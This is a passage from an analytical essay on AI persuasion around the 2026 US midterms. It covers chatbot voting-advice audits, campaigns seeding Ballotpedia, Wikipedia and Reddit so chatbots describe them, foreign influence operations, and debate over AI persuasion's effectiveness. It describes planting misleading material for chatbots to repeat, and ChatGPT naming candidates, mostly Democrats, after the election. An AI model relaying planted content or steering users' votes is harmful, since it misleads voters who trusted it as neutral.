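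Jungherr and Rauchfleisch take this as a limit on how far campaigns can expand automated persuasion. But the five outcomes on which AI did consistently worse don't include willingness to take part in the conversation, the outcome that most directly determines how many people a chatbot can reach. Their results are better evidence that using AI damages a campaign's reputation than that voters who would talk to a human will refuse to talk to a chatbot.

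Participants were also judging a description rather than answering a real message. Someone who disapproves of campaign chatbots in a survey may still reply to one that asks about local schools, while someone who expresses interest may ignore a message that arrives during dinner. A campaign could measure how voters actually respond by randomly assigning them to texts that offer a conversation with either a volunteer or an AI, then counting replies.

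### Voters who ask a chatbot themselves

When voters bring their questions to chatbots, the chatbots already have an audience. The Princeton researchers had audited ChatGPT's election answers just before the midterms. About a week after the midterms, they repeated the audit with 167 users in the same five states. They changed some questions to the past tense, such as whom a user concerned about the cost of living should have voted for.

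*After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (CITP Blog, 2026) reports that ChatGPT named a candidate as the better match in 34 of 616 answers after the election, compared with 2 of 576 before it. Most of the candidates it named were Democrats. Before the election, 78% of its answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, an official source of voting information that OpenAI had built into ChatGPT, but none did afterwards.

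OpenAI may have relaxed its precautions after voting ended, or ChatGPT may have answered more freely because its answers could no longer affect a vote. In either case, ChatGPT gave almost no direct voting advice while it could still have influenced the result. The audits tested answers to questions the researchers had supplied, so they can't show how many voters asked such questions. That number matters as much as the slant of the answers. If a tenth of voters asked, and the answers persuaded 2% of them to support one side, that side would gain 0.2 percentage points.

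Campaigns already try to influence what chatbots tell voters. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), Jordan Haines of Run for Something, a group that helps left-leaning candidates, describes a system that tracks what chatbots say about them. Some chatbots didn't recognize the Denver area's transit board as an elected office, so a candidate for the board got himself and his opponents listed on Ballotpedia, an election reference site. Tim Chambers, a political consultant, also advises candidates to appear on Wikipedia and Reddit, which chatbots draw on.

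In the transit race, this probably just gave voters accurate information. But the same approach would let someone plant misleading material where a chatbot will find it and repeat it in its own neutral tone. The persuader would then reach people who had asked for the information and had no reason to suspect a campaign. Kalla tested a different method, and there is no comparable measurement of how much this one changes voters' minds.

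### Foreign campaigns with few readers

Covert foreign campaigns seem to have had the same trouble reaching people in 2026. CNA, citing the network analysis firm Graphika, reports that three China-linked groups of accounts on X drew most of their attention from within their own circles. The Russian state-backed operation Doppelgänger used more than 50 fake accounts, more than 150,000 posts and over 1,000 automated accounts to boost them, but its targets included Israeli and French elections as well as the American one. An Iran-linked campaign published about 100 articles under false names, mostly about relations between Iran and the United States rather than the midterms.

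These figures mainly count the material the campaigns produced, which AI makes cheap to produce. They don't show how many Americans read any of it or changed their minds because of it. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that most small operations fail to reach a wide audience, but that their material can reach one if an influencer or politician shares it.

### Whether missing evidence means missing persuasion

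Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that laboratory persuasion has not carried over to the real world. He reasons that if every campaign and intelligence agency had access to a superhuman persuader, we should expect to see it working. He published this eight days before Kalla's experiment appeared, and the covert result supports him. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) similarly forecasts that most people will keep consuming little political news and that changing public opinion durably on a large scale will remain difficult.

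Simon argues that persuasion that works well in an experiment might have little effect outside it, because getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them once they are listening. The texting figures fit this view well, since about 99% of the texts led to no conversation.

Tadepalli also treats persuasion as a test of whether AI's progress on tasks with checkable answers extends to tasks that are harder to evaluate. The evidence is less useful for that purpose because, if Simon is right, AI can persuade people well but rarely gets the chance. Its small effect on elections therefore doesn't show that it lacks the skill.

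The opposing argument is that effects of this size would not be visible in election results, whether they were a few hundred votes across many races or the 0.2 points in the example of voters asking for advice. As with the AI-made advertisements in the midterms, there is no way to know how the same candidates would have done otherwise. The Democrats' win matched the polls, but that is little reassurance, because voters whom a chatbot had already persuaded would have told pollsters their new preference.

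Successful covert campaigns are also the hardest to find. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian told CNA that some attempts may have gone unnoticed and that their targets have reasons to keep quiet. Private messages are difficult to track, and researchers depend on social media companies for data. The UK's AI Security Institute says there is little evidence so far of large-scale malicious AI persuasion, but that this could change as the technology advances.

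This reply weakens confident claims that AI persuasion has no effect, but it isn't evidence that large hidden effects exist. Kalla's experiment is more informative than a lack of reported effects after an election, because it had a control group and would have detected a covert effect half as large as the open conversation's. But it tested only one policy and one way of raising it.

Getting people's attention may also become less of an obstacle for whoever controls a chatbot that people already use every day. A campaign has to pay for each new conversation, but a chatbot's owner already has millions of them and can change how the chatbot answers without asking users.
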